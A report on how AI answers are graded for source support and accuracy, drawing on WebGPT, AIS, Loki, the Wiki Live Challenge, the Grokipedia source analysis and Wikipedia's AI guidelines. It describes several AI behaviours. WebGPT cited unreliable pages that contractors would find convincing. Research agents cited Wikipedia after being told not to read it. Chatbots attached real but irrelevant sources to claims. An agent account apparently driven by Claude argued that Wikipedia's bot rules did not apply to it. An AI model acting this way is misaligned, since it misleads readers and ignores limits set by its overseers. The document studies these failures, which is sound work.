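Earlier graders judged each output as a whole, so a single unsupported detail failed it. This approach can catch errors that checking each sentence separately would miss, such as a summary that takes every sentence from an article but puts the events in the wrong order. But an answer with one bad claim out of ten gets the same grade as one with ten bad claims. Later graders avoid this by splitting answers into claims.

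The raters judged four kinds of text. The table gives the share of rater pairs that agreed, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets. Alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Text | Is it understandable? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 80% (0.46) | 89% (0.69) |
| Answers to a series of questions | 96% (0.91) | 89% (0.76) |
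| Conversation based on Wikipedia | 93% (0.60) | 88% (0.79) |
| Descriptions of tables | 95% (0.84) | 92% (0.74) |

These figures are good for a hard task, but the raters had trained together. When two of the researchers graded 50 items from each of two tasks, the raters agreed with the researchers less often than with one another. Alpha for support fell to 0.61 for news summaries and 0.54 for answers to questions. Alpha for whether a news summary was understandable was −0.04, no better than chance.

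The researchers were usually stricter than the raters about vague wording, but not always more sensible. In one case, a system wrote that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, and the source attributed the fund to "mayer". The raters accepted the claim, but the researchers rejected it because the source might have meant a different Mayer. The same passage mentions auctions of "exclusive john mayer items", so few readers would have been misled.

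AIS also rewards copying. A program that summarized news articles by copying sentences from them passed 99.4% of the time, counting only summaries that raters could understand. Summaries by the journalists who worked on the articles passed 54.1% of the time. These results are reasonable for a measure of attribution alone, but a grader who used AIS to measure overall quality would rank the copying program above the journalists.

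Correct answers can fail the test too. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, applied the test to a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and then answered questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian or Telugu. Among answers that exactly matched the reference answer, 47% in Japanese and 7% in Telugu had no support in any passage the system had used. The system may have memorized these answers in training, but a user could not verify them from the passages.

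Individual raters in that study matched the majority 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the language. Some disagreements seemed to come from what the raters already knew. For example, when asked how many countries there are in the United States, the system answered "50". English-speaking raters accepted a passage about a country "composed of 50 states" as support, but Telugu-speaking raters, who read a translation, did not. Under a strict "according to" test the Telugu speakers were right, since the passage gives the number of states, not countries. Muller and colleagues suspect that the English speakers read the question loosely because they knew its intended meaning.

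### How WebGPT's raters judged support

Unlike AIS, OpenAI's scheme took source quality into account. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early language model, to search the web with Bing, quote passages from the pages it found, and write an answer from the quotes. Contractors compared pairs of answers to the same question, and OpenAI used their preferences to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer.

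The contractors judged whether an answer's sources supported its claims, and did not have to establish whether the claims were true. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and Nakano and colleagues thought that researching each one independently would be difficult and subjective. Judging whether sources support a claim is easier, and so is writing an unambiguous procedure for it. Contractors agree more often when the procedure is clear, so the developer needs fewer of their judgments. Users can also check the references themselves. Much the same reasoning supports Wikipedia's verifiability policy.

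An appendix sets out the procedure for comparing two answers:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not have an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any references the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers for unsupported and irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
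7. Decide which answer is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. This is close to Wikipedia's rule, which also exempts facts like the capital of France. The standard is stricter than AIS about sources, since an accurate summary of an unreliable page passes AIS but does not count as supported here. It is more lenient about familiar facts, which AIS accepts only if the source contains them.

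In the third step, contractors had to decide what made a reference reliable. The appendix gives no criteria and leaves the details to a separate instruction document. Nakano and colleagues described rating trustworthiness as one of several "difficult judgment calls", and did not expect everyone to agree with their choices. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it asked what makes a source reliable and which claims are obvious enough to need no support. Wikipedia's editors had spent years working out answers to both questions, but OpenAI called for cross-disciplinary research to develop the criteria.

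The trustworthiness ratings may have had little effect on the model. For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons, and only the final choice was compulsory in the rest. OpenAI also trained the model on the final choice alone, so an untrustworthy source counted against an answer only if it changed a contractor's overall preference. The instructions did encourage contractors to let sources affect that preference, by ranking unsupported information as the most important consideration, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. Contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one called a tie.

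Nakano and colleagues doubted that references would be enough. Their procedure rewarded a model for picking sources that contractors would find convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that thinking hard enough really can make a wish come true. It had found an unreliable page that supported this. They also worried that citations made answers look more authoritative than they were. They considered that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, but judged the risk very low because WebGPT could only search and follow links.

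Wikipedia deals with cherry-picking through its neutrality policy, which is separate from its verifiability policy. An editor who cites the one favorable study of a treatment and ignores ten unfavorable ones can satisfy the verifiability policy, since the study exists and supports the sentence, but the neutrality policy requires the other ten. WebGPT's contractors had a version of the verifiability policy, but their list of priorities included nothing like the neutrality policy. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim, a method called debate. This would at least show the grader some of the missing studies.

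### Checking claims automatically

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, published in August, show how researchers now do this work with very little human labor. They collected 3,077 questions that people had really asked chatbots and graded the answers of three models, with and without web search. To check facts they used Loki, an open-source program that works in five steps. One of the questions, whether the lithium batteries in e-cigarettes can explode, shows how it might go:

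1. **Split the answer into claims.** "Lithium batteries can overheat and explode, especially if damaged" becomes one claim about overheating, one about explosions and one about damage.
2. **Select the claims worth checking.** Loki drops material such as advice to be careful, which is neither true nor false.
3. **Write search queries.** For the claim about damage, a query might be "damaged lithium battery explosion risk".
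4. **Retrieve evidence.** Loki sends the queries to Google and collects passages that might support or refute each claim.
5. **Judge each claim.** A language model reads the passages and decides whether they bear the claim out.

Google did the searching, and GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, did everything else. Each answer received a factuality score between 0 and 1. In the second step, a program selects which claims to check, much as Wikipedia editors use the phrase "likely to be challenged" to decide which claims need a source.

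Loki checks each claim against the results of its own Google search, not the sources the model cited, so a true claim with an irrelevant link is not penalized. Ceron and colleagues score the model's sources separately, by website. Their evaluation therefore estimates whether claims are true and whether the cited websites are reputable, but it does not check whether a cited page supports the claim it accompanies, which is the question Rashkin and colleagues ask.

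| Model | Factuality without search | Factuality with search | Sources rated highly credible, factual questions | Sources rated highly credible, analytical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | 67.1% | 71.7% |

Ceron and colleagues expected web search to make answers more accurate, but only Gemini improved significantly, and Claude's score fell slightly. They suggest that smaller models may gain more from search, though the companies do not publish their models' sizes. Alternatively, models without search may stick to well-known facts that a checker can easily confirm, while models with search add details that are harder to verify. It isn't possible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

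The factuality scores also cover only factual questions, which a single verifiable source can answer. About 60% of the information-seeking questions in the wider collections were analytical and asked for advice, comparison or judgment. Ceron and colleagues did not run the claim check on answers to these questions, although such answers contain facts too. For example, an answer about the pros and cons of living in France might give figures for rents and taxes.

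### Scoring the websites

To score a model's sources, Ceron and colleagues first had GPT-5.4-mini sort the websites into ten types. They kept news, scientific, governmental, encyclopedic and archival sites and excluded the rest, including blogs, social media, businesses and nonprofits. They then looked up the remaining sites in Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), the ratings website that critics accuse of mixing political lean with accuracy. The score was the share of MBFC-rated sites that it rated highly credible.

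The score is hard to interpret because it excludes some sites. If an answer about vitamins cites a company that sells them, the citation does not lower the score, because commercial sites are not counted. Citing a good cancer charity does not raise it either. Wikipedia's editors would judge both sites, and would probably object to the vitamin company before worrying about which newspaper the answer cited.

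Many of the other sources had no rating. On factual questions, GPT-5.4 retrieved 3,023 sites, counting repeats, and the researchers found MBFC ratings for 660 citations, or about 22% if the two counts are comparable. For Gemini on analytical questions, the figures were 10,162 and 747, or about 7%. Ceron and colleagues left out blogs and businesses on purpose, which explains some of the gap. Still, GPT-5.4's 77% describes a minority of what it retrieved, and probably overrepresents news outlets because MBFC concentrates on them. Ceron and colleagues add that MBFC covers only Western sources and that anyone evaluating answers in other languages should replace it.

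They also measured how widely the models searched. GPT-5.4 used 802 different sites for factual questions, while Claude used 5,844. For each model they calculated Pielou's J, which measures how evenly a model spreads its citations:

J = H ÷ log(number of different sites)

H is Shannon entropy, which rises as citations spread across more sites. J is 1 if the model cites every site equally often, and approaches 0 if nearly all its citations go to one site. GPT-5.4 scored 0.867, the lowest of the three on factual questions, even though it had the highest share of credible sources.

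Ceron and colleagues prefer a high J because a wider range of sources exposes users to more perspectives. Evenness would not be a goal under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, since an article on vaccines should rely heavily on a few medical bodies and give little or no space to sites that oppose vaccination. A model that cited both equally often would have a higher J but give a worse answer. J is more useful for noticing that a model depends on very few sites, but someone still has to check what those sites are.

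Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) report in *MEDIAREF* that automated fact-checkers often accept the evidence they retrieve without assessing its source, or assume that a page is credible because a search engine ranked it highly. Someone could then change a verdict by publishing false material that the checker retrieves.

Instead of a bare score, they propose a written background check, a short account of an outlet's history, ownership, funding, political lean and record with fact-checkers, with links to the evidence. MBFC's text on the Canadian site Rebel News, for example, names the founders, lists advertising, subscriptions and donations as the site's sources of income, and describes false claims the site has made about vaccines. Such a text is closer than a score to an entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list. A grader with access to it can take into account that the failures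 concerned vaccines when checking a claim about something else.

Nichols and colleagues tested whether language models could write these checks for 200 news outlets, using MBFC's texts as the answer key. They gave the models access to 21,921 web documents about the outlets. GPT-4o-mini did best. Its checks matched 29.9% of the facts in MBFC's versions and contradicted 9.0%. GPT-5-mini's matched 27.8% and contradicted 5.5%. The documents helped only a little, raising GPT-5-mini's matches by about three percentage points.

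The test probably understates what the models can do. A model got no credit for finding a true and important fact missing from MBFC's text, and all the models tested are much weaker than the best current ones. The errors matter more than the omissions, because a false statement that an outlet had failed fact-checks could lead a grader to reject good evidence. Nichols and colleagues say that volunteers write MBFC's texts using a published method. Even so, a grader using those texts depends on a small organization's judgment and has no equivalent of Wikipedia's public discussions to consult.

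### What OpenAI tells its models

Laboratories also write instructions for the models that produce the answers. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the headings of its rules. Several cover the same ground as Wikipedia's policies:

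| Problem | Wikipedia's rule | OpenAI's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readers must be able to check material in a published, reliable source | "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" |
| Disagreement | Present views fairly, in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources | "Assume an objective point of view" |
| Doubt | Add a source, tag the statement or remove it | "Express uncertainty" |

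OpenAI's headings describe the qualities of a good answer, while Wikipedia's rules describe the sourcing it needs. A model can avoid factual errors by answering correctly from memory without citing anything, but an editor who did that would break Wikipedia's rule. A grader applying Wikipedia's rule can open the source and read it, whereas a grader checking whether a model avoided factual errors needs some other way to establish the facts. OpenAI's definition of "supported" in WebGPT is much closer to Wikipedia's than these headings are.

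The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, including trying to avoid factual errors, expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. A link to a good source gives users such information, since it lets them find mistakes that the model missed.

A Wikipedia editor who is unsure of a date looks for a source or leaves the date out. A chatbot can write "probably 1871" instead, so graders need a rule for hedged claims. If the source states without qualification that a building opened in 1871, a strict grader might reject the statement "according to the source, it probably opened in 1871". But marking the chatbot's claim as unsupported would penalize the model for hedging a correct date. A rater guideline could tell graders to check the date and judge the hedge separately.

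The two organizations also differ in who can set aside their rules. The Model Spec's "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The commentary labels the rule on objectivity "user-level", so a user can set it aside by requesting a one-sided essay, whereas a reader can't ask Wikipedia for a one-sided article. A grader therefore has to read the user's request before marking an answer down for bias, but a user who requests a one-sided essay has not asked for false statements in it.

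A revision in August 2026 deals with a problem that WebGPT had. It clarifies how a model should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Distinguishing the two is sensible, and Wikipedia does so with its "dubious" and "citation needed" tags. A model asked why a decimal point made spinach famous for iron should correct the premise, which is false. If someone asks why a neighbor's shop closed, the model may have no evidence that it did, which makes the premise unsupported. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for whether OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which includes default behavior on honesty and factuality.

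### One answer, four scores

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a lighthouse, and its answer makes eight claims that need a citation. The lighthouse and its history are invented.

| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lighthouse opened in 1871 | University press history | Yes | Yes |
| 2. It replaced a wooden tower | University press history | Yes | Yes |
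| 3. It is 34 meters tall | Coast guard register | Yes | Yes |
| 4. It switched to electric light in 1926 | Regional newspaper | Yes | Yes |
| 5. A storm broke its lantern in 1987 | Deprecated tabloid | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Its last keeper left in 1962 | University press history | No, it gives 1972 | No |
| 7. Ships can see it from 20 nautical miles away | None | – | Yes |
| 8. It opens to visitors in summer | None | – | Yes |

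A grader could reasonably give this answer any of four scores:

| What the grader measures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support their claim | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% |
| Claims supported by their citation | 5 ÷ 8 | 63% |
| Claims supported by a citation to an acceptable source | 4 ÷ 8 | 50% |
| Claims that are true | 7 ÷ 8 | 88% |

The first score excludes claims 7 and 8 because they have no citation to check. The second counts them as failures. The third also counts claim 5 as a failure because its source is deprecated. The fourth doesn't take citations into account and counts only the wrong date as an error. None of them measures what the answer left out, which a reviewer using Wikipedia's Good Article criteria would also consider.

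Each published method would grade the answer differently. Raters applying AIS to the whole answer would fail it, because claim 6 contradicts its source. WebGPT's definition of "supported" would give 50% if a contractor rated the tabloid unreliable and did not consider the uncited claims common knowledge. Loki would give 88% if its searches found good evidence about all eight claims, but it might find nothing on a small lighthouse's opening hours. Ceron and colleagues' credibility score might cover only the newspaper and the tabloid, because MBFC may not have rated the other two sources.

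Small changes to the answer can move the scores in different directions. If the chatbot kept its citation for claim 1 and removed the other five, the first score would rise to 100%, although the answer would be harder to check. The second and third scores would fall to 13%, and the share of true claims would stay at 88%. A developer who rewarded a model only for the first score could teach it to cite less. If the chatbot instead deleted claim 6, the first and fourth scores would both rise to 100%, the second to 71% and the third to 57%.

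Of the four claims rejected under the 50% score, which looks the most alarming, two lack a citation, one relies on a poor source, and one is false. Only the false one would leave the reader with a wrong belief about the lighthouse. An answer with four wrong dates could also score 50%, so a grader who reports this score should record why each claim failed.

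## How does AI writing fare under Wikipedia's standards?

Researchers have used some of Wikipedia's rules to score AI-written articles automatically, and volunteer editors have reviewed chatbot text that people paste into the encyclopedia. In both cases, the writing often reads like a decent encyclopedia article but does much worse when someone checks the sources.

### The Good Article criteria as a rubric

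*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) graded deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. Each system had to write an encyclopedia article, without reading Wikipedia, on a subject that already had a Good Article there. The researchers then compared the two articles.

Wang and colleagues chose from articles that editors had created between 1 March and 1 December 2025, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Of these, 304 had passed a Good Article review. The researchers ranked those 304 by number of references and depth of structure, left out simple lists, and kept 100.

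A Good Article has to be well written, verifiable, broad in coverage, neutral, stable and, if possible, illustrated. Wang and colleagues dropped the last two requirements. Using the wording of Wikipedia's guidelines, they expanded three of the others into 39 writing criteria: 21 on good writing, 10 on neutrality and 8 on breadth. All 39 count equally, so prose and layout make up more than half of the overall score. Eleven of the criteria concern wording that Wikipedia's editors try to avoid, such as "iconic" or "it is widely thought".

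An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read both articles and picked the better one on each criterion. The writing score is the share of criteria on which it picked the AI article, so a score of 50% means it picked each article equally often.

The judge could not declare a tie, even on criteria that hardly apply to most subjects. One discourages titles that combine alternative names, such as "Derry/Londonderry", and another discourages the phrase "survived by". The judge may have decided these by picking the article it rated better overall. Two criteria about the introduction also require nearly the same thing, so the score counts it twice.

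To test the judge, five PhD-level annotators compared 10 pairs of articles on every criterion, which produced 390 judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched theirs 83.6% of the time and GPT-5's 80.7%, while those of the weakest judge tested matched 72.3%. Guessing would match about half the time. The annotators read the articles with the references removed, although one criterion is whether the introduction is carefully sourced. It is also hard to know how much of the remaining disagreement came from the judge's errors without a figure for how often the annotators agreed with one another.

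### Two scores for facts

Verifiability, the fourth requirement, has two scores of its own. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first splits both articles into separate facts. Coverage is how much of the Wikipedia article's content the AI article also contains:

coverage = Wikipedia facts that the AI article states ÷ all facts in the Wikipedia article

For each Wikipedia fact, the program finds the ten most relevant statements in the AI article, and the model checks whether they confirm the fact. If a Wikipedia article has 150 facts and the AI article confirms 45 of them, coverage is 30%. A fact scores zero whether the AI article omits it or contradicts it.

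The other score measures attribution:

reference accuracy = statements that the cited page supports ÷ all statements paired with a citation

The model pairs each statement with the next citation in the text, so one reference at the end of a paragraph can cover several sentences, as it can in a Good Article. The program then downloads the cited page, and the model checks the statement against it.

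The table gives the results as percentages. LangChain is an open-source research agent that can run on different models. Two systems have no reference scores because they often failed to format their citations properly.

| System | Writing criteria won | Coverage | Reference accuracy | Statements contradicting Wikipedia | Statements contradicting the cited page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.3 | 28.8 | 67.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
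| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.6 | 21.0 | 67.6 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.2 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.1 | 25.1 | 57.4 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok Deep Search | 28.4 | 20.7 | 60.6 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4 | 29.2 | 28.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 25.2 | 22.2 | 61.4 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 24.7 | 2.9 |
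| Doubao Deep Research | 19.1 | 23.0 | 37.1 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 15.1 | 22.7 | – | 9.9 | – |
| Deep Researcher | 2.3 | 5.6 | – | 10.0 | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a substantial gap between AI and human articles. On writing, most of the systems show that gap, but the top two beat the Good Articles on more than half of the criteria. The judge may have favored a model from its own family, but that can't fully explain the result, since it ranked GPT-5 second and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's articles only 35.2%.

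Gemini 3 Pro may also have benefited from reading the Wikipedia article it was competing with. Nearly a quarter of its statements cited that article, despite the instruction not to read Wikipedia, as did a third of Perplexity's. The researchers removed these statements before calculating coverage, but they don't describe a similar correction to the writing score. LangChain with GPT-5 almost never cited the Wikipedia article, so its 53.6% is more convincing.

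No system covered a third of Wikipedia's facts. In the article on parasitic ants, all the systems gave the general definitions but missed precise figures, such as gene counts. Low coverage is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because two careful people writing about the same ant would also choose different facts. To interpret a coverage score of 30.8%, one would need to know how much of a Good Article a second human writer would reproduce.

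For LangChain with GPT-5, the cited pages supported 67.6% of statements (its reference accuracy) and contradicted 3.1%. If both figures cover the same statements, the pages neither supported nor contradicted the other 29%. Some of those pages were probably behind paywalls or failed to load, which is one reason Wang and colleagues treat reference accuracy as a supplementary measure. They attribute GPT-4.1's reference accuracy of 7.3% to a lack of citations, so statements without citations also seem to lower the score.

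Of the eleven systems, GPT-4.1 contradicted its cited pages least often and Wikipedia most often. Wang and colleagues suggest that it accurately repeated wrong information from poor sources. It may also have contradicted its cited pages rarely because it cited so little. Wang and colleagues praise GPT-5 for low conflict with both its cited pages and Wikipedia, but it had the third-highest rate of conflict with Wikipedia. A conflict with Wikipedia can also mean that Wikipedia is wrong.

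The Good Article criteria require reliable sources, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Rashkin and colleagues tested for that. Wang and colleagues also didn't check the Good Articles' own citations, so there is no human score to compare with the 67.6%.

The AI articles were collected between 15 and 19 December 2025, and the leading laboratories have released much stronger models since then. The scores in the table should therefore not be taken to describe current systems, but the rubric can be run again on new Good Articles.

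### Grading Grokipedia by its sources

*What did Elon change?*, by contrast, rates the sources that Grokipedia cites but does not check whether they support the text. Its two researchers, one of whom also works part time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly all of the site, in the three days after Grokipedia launched. They then looked up the domains cited in these articles, and in the matching Wikipedia articles, in Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

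| Rating on Wikipedia's list | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

These categories add up to 15.6% of Wikipedia's citations and 13.2% of Grokipedia's, and most of the rest went to unrated domains.

The difference looks larger when counted by article, partly because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources in total and each one is another chance to include a bad one. Grokipedia cited a blacklisted source in 5.5% of its articles, compared with 0.6% of the Wikipedia articles. Among the articles that Grokipedia did not label as adapted from Wikipedia, the share was 11.7%, compared with 0.9% for their Wikipedia counterparts. On subjects that Wikipedia classes as controversial, 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source and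 85.5% cited a generally unreliable one.

Wikipedia has an advantage in this test because its editors have spent years removing the sources that their own list rejects. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that Hause Lin and colleagues built from several expert ratings of news sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, domains scoring 0.6 or more received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Domains scoring below 0.2 received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times Wikipedia's share. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and Infowars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither.

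The ratings may still understate the quality of Grokipedia's sources, because a citation to an uncontroversial journal may earn no credit on Wikipedia's list or from Lin's scores, which are for news sites. Of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains, 19 were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's, while Wikipedia relied more on news outlets.

Grokipedia linked to conversations with its own chatbot, Grok, 1,050 times, and neither list would catch these citations. Its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites one such conversation for a sentence about a food contamination scandal. Someone had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok ended its reply by calling the dirt "some solid, some speculative". The source is on a well-known website and may well contain the claim, but it is another answer from the same family of models.

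### A real source that does not contain the claim

Wiki Education teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, and by its own count it brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

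Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, the problem Wiki Education had expected. More than two-thirds failed verification because plausible sentences cited real sources on the right subject that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

An invented reference is easy to catch by searching for its title, but a real, irrelevant source takes a little longer. In *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) describes an example given by WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors founded in 2023. AI-written passages in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French works that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A reader of French would notice the mismatch within a page or so.

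The failure that Wiki Education found takes the most work to catch. A checker can confirm a claim by finding one supporting passage, but may have to read the whole source to establish that the claim isn't there. A claim missing from its source may still be true. In the lighthouse example, the cited history contradicted the date of the last keeper's departure. If the history had never mentioned the keeper, a grader couldn't have used it to tell whether the date was right.

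One likely explanation is that a chatbot writes a sentence from what it learned in training, as Muller and colleagues' system may have done, and then attaches a source that fits the subject. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, describes the problem similarly in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (Wiki Education, September 2026). Ross says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to its source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Jimmy Wales thinks that newer models invent less but that the problem is still "very, very bad", according to Kitson's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026).

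Ross's remark is more recent than Wang and colleagues' scores but is not a measurement. The two also seem to disagree, since the best agents in December 2025 had support for about two-thirds of their statements, while most of Wiki Education's flagged articles had support for almost none. The tools may explain the difference, because a deep research agent reads web pages before writing, whereas many of the students' articles date from a time when chatbots often answered from memory.

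Wiki Education did not review unflagged articles in the same way, so the study can't show how much worse the AI text was than the students' own writing. People also misreport sources, but the one-in-eight error rate from the folic acid research is far lower than the rate in an article where nearly every cited sentence fails verification.

From the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education checked participants' edits with Pangram in near real time and emailed anyone whose edits it flagged. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles that term, but the figure was 5%. The warnings probably helped, although there was no comparison group. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update six months after the first review, reports that staff have no good way to measure how much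 AI writing Pangram misses.

The update also describes a procedure that would suit a grader. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the person who added it to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph it came from. If the person can do this, the text may return. Like Wikipedia's burden of proof, this puts the work on whoever supplied the claim. It also lets the checker compare two short passages instead of searching the whole source. An AI system could supply the same kind of quotations with its answer, but the grader would still have to check that each one appears in the source and isn't taken out of context.

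### What experienced editors do with AI text

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 people who had used language models for their Wikipedia edits. The participants complained most often that the output broke Wikipedia's three core content policies. It praised its subjects, with phrases such as "it's one of the best", and it invented facts and references, especially on obscure subjects. One editor said that the search tool Perplexity sometimes gave no sources and sometimes cited "unreliable junk commercial websites".

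Experienced editors treated the output as a draft to check and rewrite. One checked every word. Another generated an answer several times and compared the results from different chatbots, which can expose a guess but won't catch a mistake the models share. An editor with 20 years' experience used ChatGPT to find a missing section for an article about a vegetable, and confirmed the information before adding it. Several thought their work had improved, and one cited fewer corrections from other editors as evidence.

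New editors could not filter the output in the same way because they did not yet know the rules. The 20-year veteran said that a newcomer would just "accept, accept, accept". One newcomer read the text several times but could not tell which parts were unsuitable until another editor pointed them out. Other editors quickly spotted and rejected newcomers' AI text, but an experienced participant received high praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done.

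Zhou and colleagues relied on editors' own accounts and did not check the articles. Only four of the 16 editors had been editing for less than two years, and one of those had already made more than 5,000 edits. The contrast between experts and beginners is therefore based on few people, though it fits Wiki Education's experience with students. The contrast also complicates any score for "AI writing" on Wikipedia, because text that an expert has checked and rewritten may no longer look like AI writing and may be left out of the sample.

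### The March 2026 guideline

English Wikipedia adopted its first general rule on AI writing on 24 November 2025. Under this guideline, editors should not use language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles.

Since 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has prohibited using a model to generate or rewrite article content, because such text often violates several core content policies. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from another language edition, under separate rules. The guideline warns that a model asked only to polish a sentence can change its meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it. 404 Media reported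 similar problems in AI translations that swapped sources, added unsourced sentences or cited unrelated material.

Quartz reports a vote of 40 to 2, while Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions only "more than 40 editors" and overwhelming support. The exact count matters little in a request for comment.

Workload was a large part of the case for the ban. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of AI Cleanup, proposed the guideline under the username Chaotic Enby, with help from the project. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about language models. Earlier that month, an account called TomWikiAssist, which said it was driven by Anthropic's Claude, had created articles and argued that Wikipedia's rules for bots should not apply to it. Editors blocked it. In *Entirety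 of Wikinews to be shut down*, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) call this the first block of a self-proclaimed AI agent, though they think a person probably set it up. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run "24 hours per day" and disrupt Wikipedia on a larger scale than any human editor.

Some editors also care who writes the encyclopedia, regardless of its accuracy. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write their content. A participant in Zhou and colleagues' study had seen others severely criticize an article for being AI-generated.

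Editors of German Wikipedia had gone further a month earlier. They voted 208 to 108 to ban text created or edited by language models, both in articles and on discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Repeat offenders can be permanently blocked.

These bans make sense for volunteers who have to check text that takes almost no effort to produce. A grader of AI answers can't use them, because every answer would fail. The reason given for the English guideline is more useful because it lists the policies that AI text tends to break, and a grader can test an answer against each one.

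### How volunteers look for it

The guideline does not let editors punish someone merely because their prose sounds like a chatbot's, since some people write that way. Editors need more evidence, and the guideline recommends checking whether the text complies with the core content policies.

AI Cleanup's advice follows the same order, according to 林. Volunteers use odd phrasing or formatting to choose which sentences to examine, then check whether the citations support them. If they find a problem, they look at the article's first version and the same editor's other recent additions to see how widespread the problem is. When they are unsure whether someone used AI, they ask. A high score from a detector is not a valid reason for speedy deletion, because rewording can fool detectors and people sometimes use the same phrases as models. One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for citations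 that don't match their claims, but Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

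## Do people and models apply such rules consistently?

A rubric is useful only if different graders apply it in much the same way. People given a claim and a fixed set of documents usually agree on whether the documents support the claim. Graders are much less consistent about whether wording is neutral, when to call a claim unverifiable, and how far to discount a poor source. Language models also differ in how strict they are, even with the same instructions.

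### Support and independence

*GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI search systems that recommend products. Sellers can fill a listing with claims that match what shoppers search for, with or without evidence, so the researchers wanted to check the claims before ranking the products. For each search, they collected evidence from listing records, buyers' reviews and certification registries. Two annotators independently gave each of 370 claims one of five labels: supported by an independent source, supported only by the listing record, merely asserted by the seller, unsupported, or impossible to judge from the collected evidence. They also rated how independent the evidence was of the seller.

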